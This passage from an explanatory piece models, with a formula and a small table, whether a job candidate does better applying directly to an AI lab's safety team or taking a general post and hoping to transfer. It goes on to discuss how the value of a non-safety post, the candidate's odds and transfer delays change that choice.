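A candidate who knows the team before accepting can refuse a post that is worse than their alternative. The general route is then worth

g[m + (1 − m)max(w, 0)],

where max(w, 0) is the larger of w and 0. If v = 0, for example, then w = 0.2, an average general offer is worth 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the route is worth 0.06 × 0.32, or about 0.019. A candidate who has to accept before learning the team can't refuse a bad match, so w replaces max(w, 0).

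| Value of staying on the other team (v) | Value of the other post (w) | General route, team known before accepting | General route, team unknown before accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| −0.5 | −0.20 | 0.009 | −0.001 |

The general route narrowly beats the direct route's 0.03 in the first row and loses in the others. A general offer is twice as likely as a direct one in this example, so the general route wins only if an average general offer is worth more than half as much as a safety post. Few general offers are for safety teams, so the result depends mostly on how much a post on another team is worth. The two routes are equal when v is about 0.26. With no chance of a transfer, the general route's figure in the first row would fall from 0.031 to 0.024, and the direct route would win.

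Much of the disagreement among advisers is about v. For a job building frontier models, Mowshowitz would presumably put v far below zero, while the expert who tells junior people to go for such jobs would put it above zero. The last row shows why someone who thinks the other job would be harmful should insist on knowing the team before accepting.

The candidate's chances can also change the ranking. If a researcher with strong papers is as likely to get a direct offer as a general one, the general route is better only if a non-safety post is worth more than a safety post. A software engineer with no record in safety might have only a 0.01 chance of a direct offer, in which case the general route would be better even with v = 0.

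The model counts a safety post in three years' time as equal to one today, and it leaves out any good or harm the person does while waiting to transfer. If the delay halved the value of a transfer, the figure for v = 0 would fall from 0.019 to 0.014.

It also makes the candidate choose one route. If the chances were independent and the lab allowed both applications, using both routes would be worth about 0.049 with v = 0, more than either route alone. In practice the chances are linked, because the same weakness can lead both applications to fail. At Anthropic, a failed general application could also mean a 12-month wait before a direct one.

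The best alternative may be much better than the candidate's current job. Someone who could do safety research at a nonprofit or a government institute should count that research as 0, which lowers v for a non-safety post at a lab.
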